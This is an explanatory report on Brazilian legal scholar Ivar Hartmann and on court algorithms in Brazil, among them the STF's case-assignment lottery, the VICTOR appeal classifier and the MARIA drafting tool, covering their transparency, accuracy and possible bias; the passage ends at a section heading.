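# Ivar Hartmann on artificial intelligence in Brazilian courts

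## Ivar Hartmann and the arrival of AI in Brazil's courts

Ivar Hartmann is a Brazilian law professor who studies courts through large datasets. He teaches at Insper, a private institute of higher education in São Paulo, and much of his work concerns the Supreme Federal Court (STF), Brazil's highest court. He has also commented on the software that courts use. Brazilian courts use a lot of software to assign cases to judges, sort appeals by legal question and draft summaries for judges to edit.

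His Insper profile, *Ivar Alberto Glasherster Martins Lange Hartmann*, lists a doctorate in public law from the State University of Rio de Janeiro (UERJ), a master's degree from the Pontifical Catholic University of Rio Grande do Sul and an LL.M. from Harvard Law School. From 2012 to 2020 he worked at FGV Direito Rio, the Rio de Janeiro law school of the Getulio Vargas Foundation. He coordinated its legal data science centre, the Center for Technology and Society, and Supremo em Números ("the Supreme Court in numbers"), a research project that turned STF records into data. He is now an associate professor at Insper.

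Supremo em Números began before Hartmann joined the school. It started in 2010 under Joaquim Falcão, a professor of constitutional law, and its members were the first to build a comprehensive database of the court's decisions, according to *Researchers create large databases to analyze STF decisions*, an April 2025 article in the magazine *Pesquisa FAPESP*. The group published annual reports until 2020. Such researchers work from outside the court and copy data from the STF's website, so they can count only what the court publishes there. At Insper, Hartmann has continued to work this way with two colleagues, using a database of about 2 million individual votes.

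Ivar Hartmann is a different person from Fabiano Hartmann Peixoto, a professor at the University of Brasília who worked on VICTOR, the STF's appeal-sorting system, and whom other writers often cite as "Hartmann". Checking the initials in citations helps tell them apart. *Text clustering applied to data augmentation in legal contexts* (2024) cites both men, listing "Hartmann F" for a paper on VICTOR and "Hartmann IA" for Nunes and Hartmann's *A quantitative approach to ranking corporate law precedents* (2022).

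### The STF, the CNJ and the path of an appeal

The STF has eleven justices, who sit as a full bench or in two panels. They try certain high officials for crimes, rule on whether laws are constitutional even without a concrete dispute, and hear appeals on constitutional questions from other courts.

The National Council of Justice (CNJ) oversees the administration of the courts, collects their statistics and issues rules for them, including rules on AI. It does not hear such appeals. The president of the STF also presides over the CNJ, and Justice Edson Fachin holds both posts in 2026. The CNJ has no authority over the STF itself, according to the Council's *Justiça em Números 2025* (2025).

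Most of the STF's work comes from other courts, much of it through the extraordinary appeal. A party that has lost in a lower court and believes the ruling violates the Constitution files the appeal with that court, which checks the formal requirements. If the court refuses to forward the appeal, the party can contest the refusal before the STF.

Until the STF assigns an appeal to another justice, the court's president acts as the reporting justice and can reject it if it is plainly inadmissible (Lira, Santos and Miranda, 2020, *Juízo de admissibilidade no Supremo Tribunal Federal*). An appeal may be inadmissible because it is late, the fees are unpaid, or the court has already found the question too narrow to take. Appeals that pass this screening go to one of the other justices.

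The last of those grounds is called general repercussion. An extraordinary appeal must raise a constitutional question that matters beyond the parties, and under the Constitution the STF can refuse an appeal for lack of general repercussion only by a two-thirds vote of its justices. When the court accepts a question, it becomes a numbered theme, and lower courts apply the eventual ruling to every case that depends on that question. Theme 1291, for example, concerns whether drivers who work through ride-hailing apps are employees of the platforms. The STF had it on the agenda for 24 June 2026 but postponed it, and thousands of similar cases across the country depend on the answer, according to Correio Braziliense's *Julgamento sobre uberização X pejotização adiado* (2026). For most litigants with a question like this, the decisive step is matching their case to a theme, because the ruling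 in another person's case then governs theirs.

A reporting justice (*relator* in Portuguese) manages the case, rules on urgent requests and usually votes first if the case goes to the other justices. Many cases never reach the other justices, because the reporting justice, acting alone, can reject an inadmissible appeal or decide one that settled precedent already covers. In 2024, justices acting alone issued four out of every five STF decisions, according to Pesquisa FAPESP.

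It can therefore matter a great deal who that justice is. Belisário (2018), reporting for the news agency Agência Pública, gives the example of Jacob Barata Filho, a businessman known as the "king of the buses". The STF's lottery assigned his habeas corpus petition to Justice Rosa Weber. A week later the court moved it to Justice Gilmar Mendes, who already had the related investigation, and Mendes arranged Barata Filho's release the same day. Weber might have done the same, but the episode helps explain why lawyers care how the court assigns cases.

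### The caseload

*Courting AI* (Belli, Nunes and colleagues, 2026), a chapter on how Brazilian courts use AI, reports that in 2024 the STF issued 115,563 decisions and the Supreme Court of the United States issued 60. The numbers measure somewhat different things, because the American justices choose their few cases from thousands of petitions, while much of the Brazilian total consists of one justice disposing of one appeal. Still, if divided equally, the Brazilian total would be about 10,500 decisions a year for each justice, or roughly forty per working day. Nobody can read forty case files a day, so clerks must do much of the preparation, and the court has aimed most of its software at their work.

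The STF's difficulty is the rate at which new cases arrive. It has few old cases. Of the 18,760 pending on 30 June 2025, three-quarters were less than a year old and only about 4 percent were more than five years old (STF, 2025).

In the rest of the judiciary, the backlog is enormous but shrinking. Courts began 2026 with 75,011,830 pending cases, down from about 79.1 million for 2024 and 84.4 million for 2023, according to CNJ data in Brasil 247's *Fachin defende uso de IA no Judiciário* (2026). The CNJ had earlier put the December 2024 figure at 80.6 million, which would also mean a decline. In 2025, courts received 29.9 million cases, almost as many as the 30.8 million they resolved, according to the CNJ's *Monitoramento da Estratégia Nacional do Poder Judiciário* (2026), which tracks the courts' annual targets.

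Fachin cited the figure of 75 million cases in June 2026, when the CNJ launched Atalaia, an AI platform for spotting abusive and artificial lawsuits across the country. He said this was nearly one case for every two voters and a sign that the Brazilian state still responds inefficiently. Officials usually argue for court AI by pointing first to the volume of work.

The STF turned to AI fairly late in its attempts to cope with its caseload. According to Belli and colleagues, the court first hired more staff and standardised its rulings on repetitive questions, while legal reforms gave it binding precedents and general repercussion. VICTOR followed in 2018. In 2022 the court added RAFA, which labels cases by the United Nations development goals they relate to, and in 2023 it added VitorIA, which groups similar cases without a predefined list of themes. The court introduced MARIA, its first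 tool for writing text, in December 2024.

Other courts have moved at least as fast. The CNJ's survey for 2024 found 178 AI initiatives in the judiciary, and nearly half of the courts reported some use of generative AI, meaning models that write new text. That survey was still the latest in March 2026, according to *Brazil* (2026), a country profile from the University of Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government. The number of initiatives is probably higher now. It also depends on what counts as AI, since some of the courts' best-known programs follow fixed instructions and don't learn from data.

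### Three kinds of court software

The simplest kind is rule-based assignment, in which a program applies rules written by people. The STF uses it in its case lottery, which assigns each new case to a reporting justice. The draw is random, but the justices' odds are not equal. The court's president is left out while in office and receives extra cases afterwards to compensate. A justice's chances also depend on the class of case and on how many cases that justice already has. The court had not published the exact weights when Belisário investigated the system.

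An error in the lottery is hard to recognize, because the assignment of a case to a particular justice is equally consistent with a fair draw and a rigged one. The error can only lie in the rule or in how the program carries it out, and to find it an outsider needs either the rule itself or the results of a great many draws. The court's presidency is in charge of the lottery and its judicial secretariat operates it, so the administration is responsible for any error, which arises before a reporting justice has opened the file.

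A classifier, by contrast, is a program that learns from labelled examples to assign a document or case to one of several fixed categories. VICTOR, a classifier the STF built with the University of Brasília, suggests to clerks which theme of general repercussion an appeal belongs to. There is usually a right answer. A competent lawyer can read the appeal and say whether it raises the question in the theme, and anyone with enough checked examples can work out how often the program is wrong. A mistake harms a particular person, whose appeal may be decided on a question it did not raise.

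Responsibility for such a mistake is less clear than with the lottery, because a program suggests the theme, a clerk accepts it and a justice signs the result. Belli and colleagues are fairly relaxed about this arrangement because they think the software replaces an open question (which theme, if any, does this appeal depend on?) with an easier one (does it depend on this theme?) that a person is well placed to answer. That seems right, but a clerk who only confirms or rejects a suggestion may accept a plausible theme without looking for a better one, so the quality of the human check depends partly on what the program suggests.

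MARIA belongs to the third kind, text generation. A private company built it for the STF under a contract that transfers the source code to the court. It drafts summaries of the justices' votes, reports of the facts in appeals, and first analyses of *reclamações*, which are complaints that another court or authority has disobeyed an STF precedent. Its output is prose, so it cannot be scored against a short list of categories. A draft may contain an invented fact or omit a real one, and omissions are hard to notice without checking the file, which is work the tool was meant to save.

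Belli and colleagues worry more about MARIA than about the older tools. They argue that even a summary with no false statements can do harm, because it selects the facts on which the judge will form a view. The same objection applies to the clerks' summaries that justices relied on long before MARIA. But a single model can leave out the same kinds of facts across thousands of files, whereas clerks differ in what they omit. The justice who signs the ruling is still responsible for it, but may have relied on a selection of facts that no person made.

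All three kinds exist outside the STF. The Blavatnik School of Government lists MANADUS, a program in the state of Roraima that assigns court orders to bailiffs by zone and location; ATHOS, which groups similar appeals at the Superior Court of Justice, the highest court for non-constitutional matters; and ASSIS, which drafts decisions for judges in Rio de Janeiro in each judge's own style. The CNJ can make rules for these three programs. It oversees every court except the STF, so its rules on algorithms do not by themselves apply to the STF's lottery, VICTOR or MARIA.

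### What Hartmann has addressed

Hartmann has spoken publicly about one of the STF's three systems, the lottery. In January 2018, while he coordinated Supremo em Números, he told Belisário that the court should publish the algorithm's rules and criteria in detail and set them out in an official resolution. As far as anyone outside the court can tell, the lottery is not AI in the sense now common in law. The AI bill before Brazil's Congress, for example, covers systems that infer from data how to produce their results, which a weighted draw does not do. His only known demand about a court's own algorithm therefore concerns an ordinary program whose rules the STF could write down.

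In an April 2025 interview with Pesquisa FAPESP, Hartmann discussed a different use of algorithms, predicting how a court will rule. Lawyers and their clients might use such programs to judge the cost and risk of a case. He thought some were highly accurate overall, but that none could predict the most complex and important cases.

No statement by Hartmann on VICTOR, MARIA or the CNJ's rules on AI has come to light, though he may have made one, perhaps in a newspaper column. José Luiz Nunes, who wrote the corporate law study with him, also co-wrote *Courting AI*, a chapter that examines VICTOR and MARIA closely. Hartmann did not co-write that chapter, and its opinions are those of Nunes and his co-authors.

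## Transparency: what a court should publish about its algorithms

In January 2018, Hartmann told Belisário of Agência Pública that the STF should publish its lottery rules and fix them in an official resolution. A court has to amend a resolution openly and on a known date, whereas it can change a description on its website without notice. With a resolution, someone checking an assignment made in March can look up the rule that applied then. In the published remark, Hartmann did not ask for the program's source code or an outside audit.

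In 2016 the STF refused a citizen's request for its assignment algorithm under Brazil's access-to-information law, saying that no legal provision covered its release. Yet under the court's own internal rules, the computerised assignment system is public. When Belisário asked for details of the algorithm, the court let the legal deadline pass without answering.

Silva, Simplicio and colleagues (2020) report in *A Fair, Traceable, Auditable and Participatory Randomization Tool for Legal Systems* that one of the court's main arguments for secrecy has been the access law's exception for industrial secrets. That exception covers secrets that arise from economic activity, and assigning cases to judges doesn't seem to be an economic activity. Silva and colleagues call the legal question disputed but see no technical case for secrecy. Security specialists have held for more than a century that a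 system should stay safe even when everyone knows how it works.

### Rules, code, results and audits

A court can publish four different things about a lottery, and they let a citizen check different things.

| What the court publishes | What a citizen can check | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The rules, including the weights | Each justice's odds in a given draw, and whether those odds are reasonable | Whether the program follows the rules |
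| The source code | Whether the program, as written, follows the rules | Whether the court ran that version, and ran it only once |
| The results | Patterns across thousands of assignments | Whether any single assignment was fair |
| An outside audit | What the auditor found in the working system, its records and its operators | Anything the auditor could not examine |

The number of runs matters because an operator can make a draw in private, dislike the result, draw again and publish only the second result. Stern, Simplicio and colleagues (2020) call this rerandomization in *Randomization and Fair Judgment in Law and Science*. Reading the program's code would not reveal the cheating, because the program worked correctly both times. To catch it, an auditor needs a record of every draw, and the operator must not be able to erase that record.

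The rules are probably the best of the four to start with. A lawyer who cannot program can still read a rule and object to it, and the other three are hard to interpret without the rules.

### What half a million assignments show

The STF does publish results. Belisário's team copied the court's assignment minutes from its website and built a table of 589,455 cases assigned from 2007 to 2017. The totals for the eleven seats grew similarly, except while a seat was vacant or its occupant was president of the court. The team also checked the 35 classes of case separately and generally found no large discrepancies. Júlio Canello, a political scientist, had found a similarly even spread in constitutional actions from 1988 to 2015.

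Neither Canello nor the agency treated this as proof that the draw was random. A court that assigned cases in strict rotation would also produce even totals, and any lawyer who knew whose turn came next could choose when to file. The STF's adjustment for workload makes the totals even less informative. If someone steers an important case to a chosen justice, the program lowers that justice's odds in later draws, and the totals gradually even out again.

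Marcondes, Peixoto and Stern (2018), in *Assessing randomness in case assignment*, ran a more demanding test on 625,498 cases from February 2008 to July 2017, using data that the STF supplied. For each class of case, they estimated each seat's chance of receiving the next case if all seats had so far received equal shares. These chances should have been about equal if only past share affected assignment. The differences were statistically significant in 13 of the 14 classes, though in most classes they were too small to matter in practice. In a few classes, including direct challenges to the constitutionality of laws, some seats had a noticeably higher chance than others.

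This is not evidence of rigging, because some cases skip the lottery and go straight to a justice who already has a related one, and the data did not show which cases these were. Belisário put them at 8 percent of the total, but they may cluster in particular classes of case and particular seats. Marcondes and colleagues also stress that no analysis of past results can establish whether an individual case was fairly assigned.

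Outsiders could also test whether the type of case predicts which judge receives it. *Judicial Favoritism of Politicians* (2020), a study of small claims courts in São Paulo, tested whether characteristics such as a politician's age were related to which judge heard the case, and its results supported random assignment. Researchers could similarly check whether some STF justices receive corruption cases, for example, more often than chance would explain, but they would need to know each justice's odds of being assigned a case.

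An invented example shows how much the odds can differ between justices. A court has three justices. Justice A has received 100 cases, B has received 90, and C, who has just finished a term as president, has received 60. Under the court's rule, each justice gets a number of tickets equal to 110 minus the cases already received. A holds 10 tickets, B 20 and C 50, so their chances of receiving the next case are 12.5, 25 and 62.5 percent.

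Now suppose the court keeps those odds for its next 80 cases. A should receive about 10, B about 20 and C about 50, but they receive 27, 27 and 26. A fair draw at those odds would give A 27 or more cases less than once in 100,000 tries, so either the program is faulty or someone has interfered. An outsider would need the published weights to notice the problem, because without them the even split looks like an ideal lottery.

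### Would published weights make the draw predictable?

Belisário also reported the main objection to disclosure, which is that someone who knows the algorithm, its adjustments and the past assignments can work out which justices are most likely to receive the next case. In the invented court, a litigant who wanted C would file at once, and one who feared C would wait for C's count to catch up.

Canello answered that people often confuse unequal odds with a lack of randomness. The adjustment changes each justice's chance of selection, but the selection is still random. He is right, but this only partly meets the objection, because a 62.5 percent chance of getting the preferred justice is still well worth a week's wait to a litigant.

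A better reply is that secrecy does not prevent prediction either. Keeping the weights secret mostly hides the odds from people who have neither contacts in the court nor the time to count cases. When Justice Teori Zavascki died in 2017, the court had to draw a new reporting justice for Lava Jato ("Car Wash"), the country's largest corruption investigation. The press reported that STF staff expected Edson Fachin to be drawn, and he was. Outsiders could have made a similar guess from the published minutes. Fachin's seat had been empty for almost a year before he joined, and in the last quarter of 2015 he received an average of 41 cases a day, compared with 30 for Luiz Fux and 26 for Marco Aurélio.

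A court can also publish its method while limiting how predictable the draw becomes. The Superior Electoral Court (Tribunal Superior Eleitoral), which oversees Brazil's elections, describes its system in the presentation *Distribuição PJe* (2024). Each new case adds to a judicial office's running total, and the presentation gives the formula, which multiplies the weights for the number of parties, the class of case and its subject, with further adjustments. An office whose total differs too much from the others normally sits out the draw, but the program gives it a 25 percent chance of taking part anyway, to keep the result unpredictable. In a simulation with seven offices and 100 cases, the case went to one of these offices 3.73 percent of the time. The weights in the presentation are examples, but users of the system can consult a step-by-step log for each real case.

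Some computer scientists and lawyers at the University of São Paulo would go further and let the parties take part in the draw. Silva and colleagues propose a commit-reveal draw, which adapts a method that the computer scientist Manuel Blum devised for tossing a coin over the telephone. For the invented court, with its 80 tickets, it would work like this:

1. The court publishes the numbered list of tickets. A holds 0 to 9, B holds 10 to 29 and C holds 30 to 79.
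2. The court, the prosecution and the defence each secretly choose a number from 0 to 79. Each then publishes a digital fingerprint of that number, mixed with a long random code so that nobody can guess the number from the fingerprint. This is the commitment.
3. Once all the fingerprints are public, each participant reveals the number and the code. Anyone can recompute the fingerprints to confirm that nobody has switched numbers.
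4. Everyone adds up the numbers, divides by 80 and takes the remainder. If the numbers are 61, 47 and 12, the sum is 120, the remainder is 40, and the case goes to C.

If one participant chooses a number at random and keeps it secret, every ticket has the same chance of winning, whatever the others do. The entire method is public, but nobody can know the winning ticket until the participants reveal their numbers. One round of commitments can also cover a batch of cases, which would help a court that assigns tens of thousands a year.

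The method fails if all the participants collude, which is why Silva and colleagues suggest including opposing parties. A participant can also refuse to reveal. Silva and colleagues treat this mainly as a way of blocking the draw, and note that everyone would see who was responsible. It may be more serious, because the last participant to reveal can work out the winner beforehand. If the court restarts the draw after a refusal, that participant can get a second draw by refusing whenever they dislike the first result. The court would need to penalise refusal heavily.

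A commit-reveal draw would make the result very hard to rig, but C's odds would still be 62.5 percent and publicly known, so the court would need filing rules to deal with litigants who time their petitions.

### What the STF has released since 2018

In August 2018, seven months after Hartmann's remark, the University of Brasília gave the STF an opinion on its assignment system. Abeni and Lins (2020), in *Sistema de sorteio justo, rastreável e auditável para aplicações legais*, an engineering project on fair draws, report that the university's reviewers had no objection to the release of the source code. The reviewers also said they had been unable to take the work far enough to vouch for the system's reliability. The opinion therefore leaves the STF without the assurance an audit is supposed to provide, although it did not find the system unreliable. It also makes the refusal to release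 the code harder to defend.

The STF cited this opinion two years later in its *Resolução nº 706, de 15 de outubro de 2020* (2020), which Fux signed as president. The resolution requires every case file to include a certificate showing the parameters used to assign the case. The staff member in charge must record the legal rule applied and name any justices excluded from the draw, and the court must publish the assignment information on the case's web page. The certificate should help address a former STF aide's complaint to Belisário that the published minutes certified who won the draw without explaining why.

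Several provisions make the system harder to manipulate. The STF must run the draws at set times that it announces in advance, and generally take cases in the order they arrive. If a litigant withdraws a petition after seeing which justice received it and then files it again, it goes to the same justice. When a case is assigned without a draw because it is related to another case, two senior officials and the court's presidency must usually approve the assignment. Jacob Barata Filho's petition moved from one justice to another under this related-case rule before the resolution existed.

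This is about half of what Hartmann asked for. The STF now has an official resolution on how it assigns cases that sets out much more procedure than before. But the resolution contains no weights and no formula, and it does not define the "parameters" that the certificate must show. If the certificates listed each justice's odds at the moment of the draw, researchers could collect them and run the test from the invented example on real cases. If they list only the class of case and the excluded justices, the central question is still open. The resolution also created a working group to propose further improvements, so the court may have published more since.

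### Applying the demand to VICTOR

This report, not Hartmann, extends his demand to VICTOR. The demand is awkward to apply to VICTOR because nobody wrote its rules. The program learned from examples, and the result is a large set of numbers that would mean nothing to a reader of a resolution. Publishing the source code would not help much either, since the code mostly describes how the program learns.

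Maranhão, Junquilho and Tasso (2023), in *Transparência sobre o emprego de Inteligência Artificial no Judiciário*, divide up the problem more practically. The CNJ ordered courts in 2020 to be transparent about AI, but they found no agreement on what a court should tell whom. They separate transparency about a system's use, its operation, and its benefits and risks, and they distinguish people inside the court from those outside. Junquilho held a research grant on the VICTOR project and Tasso is a judge in São Paulo, so both know the courts' side well.

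For VICTOR, transparency about use would mean telling the parties that a program suggested the theme for their appeal. Transparency about operation would cover the themes it can recognise, the appeals used to train it, the date of its last retraining and what the clerk sees on the screen. To be transparent about benefits and risks, the STF would publish the time saved and the error rate for each theme, because a program with a good average can still often get a particular theme wrong. Clerks need those error rates as much as lawyers do, because they have to decide when to distrust a suggestion.

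The STF appears to fall some way short of this. Coelho's (2025) master's dissertation, *O sistema Victor e a abertura institucional do Supremo Tribunal Federal*, draws on the court's answers to eleven questions about VICTOR. Coelho concluded that VICTOR had brought significant gains in speed but that the court was not open enough about how it works. An internal team largely controls the system, and the STF does not publish the matches VICTOR proposes. This makes VICTOR harder for outsiders to check than the lottery, for which they at least have hundreds of thousands of results to count.

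It would probably be most useful for the court to release a list of VICTOR's suggestions beside the themes that the clerks and justices finally chose. The STF would have to leave out sealed cases, and some lawyers might study the list to learn how to word an appeal so that the program misses an unfavourable theme. A clerk who reads the appeal should catch most such attempts. Hartmann's demand carries over most easily to the decisions people make about the program: which themes it covers, how accurate it must be before the court uses it, who approves a new version and what a clerk must check before accepting a suggestion. The STF could put all of these in a resolution.

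## Efficiency and bias: sorting appeals and measuring the court

VICTOR's main purpose is to save clerks' time. *VICTOR* (2020), by Luz de Araujo, de Campos and colleagues, computer scientists on the project, reports that the court received roughly 42,000 cases every six months and that its staff spent 22,000 hours sorting them. That is about half an hour per case.

### From scanned pages to a theme

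An appeal reaches the STF as PDF files, many of them scans with stamps, stains and handwriting. About a tenth run several documents together without an index. The published version of VICTOR handles them like this:

1. The program checks whether a file contains usable text. If it contains only images, or the text is poor, character-recognition software reads the page.
2. The program cleans the text. It drops very common words, cuts the others down to their stems and turns each reference to a statute into a single symbol, so that "Lei 11.419" becomes LEI_11419.
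3. A classifier labels the pages by type. Five types matter most to the clerks: the ruling under appeal, the extraordinary appeal itself, the challenge to a refusal to forward it, court orders and trial judgments. Everything else is "other".
4. A second set of classifiers, one for each theme, scores the appeal. VICTOR suggests every theme that scores at least 0.5, so an appeal can receive several.
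5. A clerk checks the suggestion.

In *Projeto Victor*, Inazawa, Fabiano Hartmann (the Brasília professor, not Ivar Hartmann) and colleagues describe much the same sequence. They add that, as a useful by-product, the court can now search and edit text that used to be an image.

Whole appeals were too long for the neural networks the team tried on single pages, so the theme classifiers work from word counts. They give a word a high weight if it appears often in one appeal and rarely in the others, and they ignore word order. Word order matters less for sorting by theme, because two appeals that argue opposite sides of a pension question use much the same vocabulary and belong under the same theme.

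### How accurate was it?

Luz de Araujo and colleagues trained and tested these classifiers on 45,532 appeals, containing 692,966 documents and about 4.6 million pages. Court staff had labelled most of the documents by type. An earlier experiment by Braz, da Silva and colleagues used only 6,814 documents, which four lawyers labelled by hand (*Document classification using a Bi-LSTM to unclog Brazil's supreme court*, 2018).

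The classifiers covered the 28 most frequent themes and grouped the rest into one category. The STF had defined 1,082 themes by 2021, according to legal scholar de Morais's *O Uso da Inteligência Artificial na Repercussão Geral* (2021), so VICTOR could identify fewer than 3 percent of them individually.

The developers report their results as F1 scores, which combine precision, the share of appeals placed under a theme that belong there, and recall, the share of the theme's appeals that the program finds. If P is precision and R is recall, F1 is 2PR/(P + R), usually multiplied by 100. A program that places 100 appeals under a theme, 80 of them correctly, but misses another 80 has a precision of 0.8, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 score of about 62.

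The best model scored 90 overall, with large differences between themes:

| Theme | Question | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| 951 | A pay adjustment for federal employees | 99.5 |
| 800 | Appeals from small claims courts | 98.7 |
| 6 | Costly medicine for seriously ill people who cannot afford it | 77.8 |
| 339 | The duty of judges to give reasons | 74.5 |
| 232 | Compensation for people wrongly listed as bad debtors | 69.3 |

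In the case study *Inteligência Artificial no Poder Judiciário*, University of Brasília legal scholars Junquilho and Maia Filho (2021) report a higher overall score of 92.7 for 27 themes. They explain that narrow themes such as 951 are easy to recognise, while broad ones such as 339 overlap with others. Breadth can't fully explain the scores, because the fairly specific theme 232 scored lowest. But it matters in practice, because many of the broadest themes are procedural and more than half of the cases they studied raised procedural questions.

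Overall scores can also overstate how well a program performs. In the document-sorting task, a program that labelled every page "other" would score 87 if common categories counted for more, but 16 if all six counted equally. The real classifier scored 95 on the first measure and 71 on the second. When it also took account of neighbouring pages, it scored 95 and 75.

These figures are all historical. A doctoral thesis by Passos (2022) still described VICTOR as a tool the STF would use in future. By 2025 Coelho was treating it as implemented, and the Blavatnik School of Government lists it among Brazil's court tools in its 2026 profile. VICTOR is therefore probably still in use, but no 2026 STF statement was found to confirm this, and no accuracy figure was found for the version its clerks now have.

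### Forty minutes or a few seconds

The best-known claim about VICTOR is that it cut the initial analysis of a case from 40 minutes to a few seconds. Ferari and Becker (2020) state it this way in *Victor*, a discussion by a judge and a lawyer. According to De Morais, clerks took 30 to 40 minutes and were right 75 percent of the time, while VICTOR took four or five seconds and was right 91 percent of the time.

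The comparison is between a clerk's whole task and the program's part of it. The few seconds do not include the time a clerk spends opening the appeal and reading some of it to check the suggestion.

In an invented example, a court receives 10,000 appeals. Clerks take 40 minutes to sort each one by hand and are right 75 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for the program. When a clerk checking the program's work finds a wrong theme, the clerk sorts that appeal again from the beginning, which takes another 40 minutes and gives the right answer.

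| Method | Staff hours | Appeals left under the wrong theme |
|---|---|---|
| Clerks alone | 6,667 | 2,500 |
| Program alone | 0 | 1,000 |
| Program, with a 10-minute check that catches every error | 2,333 | 0 |
| Program, with a 10-minute check that catches 80 percent of errors | 2,200 | 200 |
| Program, with a 30-minute check that catches every error | 5,667 | 0 |

The program is worth having in every row, but the time it saves depends mostly on the length of the check, which the published claims omit. The court saves 65 percent of its sorting time with a 10-minute check, 15 percent with a 30-minute check, and none with a 36-minute check, though even then it files more appeals correctly.

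The table leaves out the effects of errors, so skipping the check seems to have no drawbacks. Suppose half of the 1,000 affected litigants notice the mistake and challenge it, and each challenge takes the court three hours. The court would spend 1,500 hours on challenges and save about 800 hours compared with doing the 10-minute check, but 500 people would still have their appeals under the wrong theme.

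*Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian Courts* (Portulans Institute, 2025) reports that many people see AI as the "holy grail" for excessive litigation. New filings could use up some of the savings, because faster courts may make suing more worthwhile and lawyers can use generative AI to write petitions cheaply. National totals cannot show how large either effect is, since filings also change with the economy and the law. A better test would compare similar courts that adopted AI at different times.

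In the hypothetical court, filings would have to nearly triple to cancel the savings if each check takes 10 minutes. If each check takes 30 minutes, an 18 percent increase would be enough.

VICTOR's developers defend it mainly by pointing to what clerks could do with the extra time. Luz de Araujo and colleagues want clerks to spend it on work that needs legal reasoning, which seems sensible. Junquilho and Maia Filho go further, writing that VICTOR certainly helped the STF decide more themes in 2020. That claim is much harder to believe without a comparison, because the justices decide the themes and VICTOR only matches appeals to them. Elsewhere in the same article, they describe most of the program's benefits as still to come.

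### Mistakes in the labels

STF staff had chosen the themes in VICTOR's training data. If they made the same mistake often enough, the program would learn it as a rule.

Suppose clerks routinely filed appeals about expensive medicine under a general theme on procedure whenever the appellant also complained about a missing expert report. The program would learn to do the same. Its developers would then test it on other appeals that the same clerks had labelled, and would count each repeated mistake as a success. If the court later retrained the program on suggestions that busy clerks had accepted, the mistake would become even harder to remove.

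This makes the reported comparison between clerks and VICTOR puzzling. If clerks were right only 75 percent of the time and their decisions supplied the labels, it is unclear what 91 percent accuracy means. If each appeal has one right theme and the 91 percent is agreement with the clerks' labels, the program's true accuracy is between 66 percent, if the clerks were right in every disagreement, and 84 percent, if the program was. The STF may have corrected many labels before it handed over the data, in which case the true figure would be closer to 91 percent.

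The developers did take some care with the labels. According to Junquilho and Maia Filho, lawyers on the team read and reread the cases for each theme, picked out the keywords that identified it and had colleagues review the list. The computer scientists then compared these keywords with those the program had found. This would help expose a program that relied on irrelevant words, but it would be less likely to expose a wrong label, because the lawyers started from the theme the staff had chosen and looked for words that fitted it. A better test would be to have two lawyers label a random sample without seeing the clerk's choice or VICTOR's.

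One of the team's experiments suggests why such a test would be worthwhile. The court's experts expected the five main document types to identify the theme and the "other" pages to add little. When Luz de Araujo and colleagues trained a version without those pages, the score on the appeals used in the experiment fell from 90 to 85. On theme 660, which concerns the right to be heard and to mount a defence, it fell from 86 to 34, though the experiment included only 49 such appeals. The "other" pages may contain legal arguments that the experts had underrated. They may also contain forms and certificates typical of particular courts or litigants, in which case the program would partly be identifying where an appeal came from instead of the legal question it raises.

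Scan quality is another possible source of bias. Appeals come from courts all over Brazil, and the program may misread more text from courts with worse scanners. The developers published scores for each theme but not for each court of origin or type of litigant, so outsiders cannot tell whether the program makes more errors for some groups than for others. They did release a dataset for other researchers, which most courts do not do.

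Assigning an appeal to the wrong theme can end the case, because the STF rejects appeals that fall under themes to which it has refused general repercussion. It had refused 338 themes by 2021. The court already judges appeals in batches, and De Morais worries that a litigant in the wrong batch may never get a justice's individual attention. He asks what would stop the court from treating VICTOR's groups the same way.

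He also sees a problem even when VICTOR matches an appeal to the correct theme. When the STF allowed animal sacrifice in religions of African origin, most justices relied on evidence that the animals did not suffer and that worshippers ate the meat. The court's one-sentence summary of the ruling mentions neither fact. A later case about a ritual in which nobody eats the animal could match the summary and still differ from the case the justices decided. This problem is older than VICTOR, since clerks also work from the summaries, but a program that applies them quickly and consistently gives people fewer chances to notice such differences.

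The strongest argument for the program is that clerks also make mistakes, apparently many of them. Their errors are scattered among many people, while a program's recurring error can be found once and corrected everywhere, provided the STF looks for it.

### Measuring the court

Hartmann has made no known statement about the speed or bias of court classifiers. His remark to Pesquisa FAPESP on the limits of prediction algorithms was about forecasting rulings. His research uses computation to study decisions a court has already made.

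With Diego Werneck Arguelhes, a law professor at Insper, and Evan Rosevear, a political scientist at the University of Southampton, he studied what influences the justices' decisions. Besides the 2 million votes, their database covers 423,000 decisions made since 1988. The STF's online summaries name the justices who dissented but not those who formed the majority, so the researchers wrote an algorithm to work out how each justice had voted. They then focused on about 8,000 cases with at least two dissenters, less than 2 percent of the total, and used statistical models to estimate the effects of the justices' careers, their gender and the court's rules.

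Justices disagreed more often in cases shown on the court's television channel. Justices who had been judges before joining the STF dissented more than their colleagues when all eleven justices sat together, but not in the smaller panels. Women dissented less than men, and even less when the reporting justice was a woman.

The finding about women is the least secure because only three have ever served on the STF, which makes it hard to separate the effect of gender from their individual habits. The television result is also ambiguous, since justices may behave differently in front of cameras, or the court may send more of its divisive cases to televised sessions.

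Other scholars doubt how much such data can explain. Eloísa Machado de Almeida of FGV's law school in São Paulo told Pesquisa FAPESP that statistics miss nuances that people can get only by following the sessions and reading the votes. Virgílio Afonso da Silva of the University of São Paulo pointed out that some unanimous decisions are important too, so choosing divided cases may bias the results. Both objections are fair, but they concern how far to trust a general conclusion about the court. If the vote-reading algorithm gets a few votes wrong at random, the estimates become slightly less precise, but no litigant wins or loses as a result, and the researchers can correct the data and rerun the analysis. If VICTOR gets an appeal wrong, the error may end someone's case even if it hardly changes the average.

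Hartmann and José Luiz Nunes studied corporate law using 282,040 decisions of the Superior Court of Justice from 2008 to 2018. The court did not list the precedents each decision cited. Insper's *Análise de redes revela jurisprudência do STJ* (2021) explains that the two researchers therefore read 80 decisions in full, marked the citations by hand and used the sample to calibrate a program that found citations in the rest. They treated the decisions as a network in which each citation links a newer decision to an older one. They gave more weight to citations from important decisions, which is similar to how search engines rank web pages.

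The three most important groups of decisions in the network came from lawsuits over phone company shares, which Brazilians could once acquire by buying a telephone line. These groups accounted for 28.9 percent of the cases with corporate law citations. A program like VICTOR could have sorted each lawsuit into the right category, but Nunes and Hartmann's ranking showed how much of the court's corporate law came from one kind of telephone contract.

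Nunes and Hartmann also write in the article that, without data on how much weight precedents carry, Brazilian legal scholars had relied on cherry-picked rulings and subjective rankings. This criticism of legal scholarship is the closest Hartmann comes to complaining about bias.

### Why the same cases keep coming

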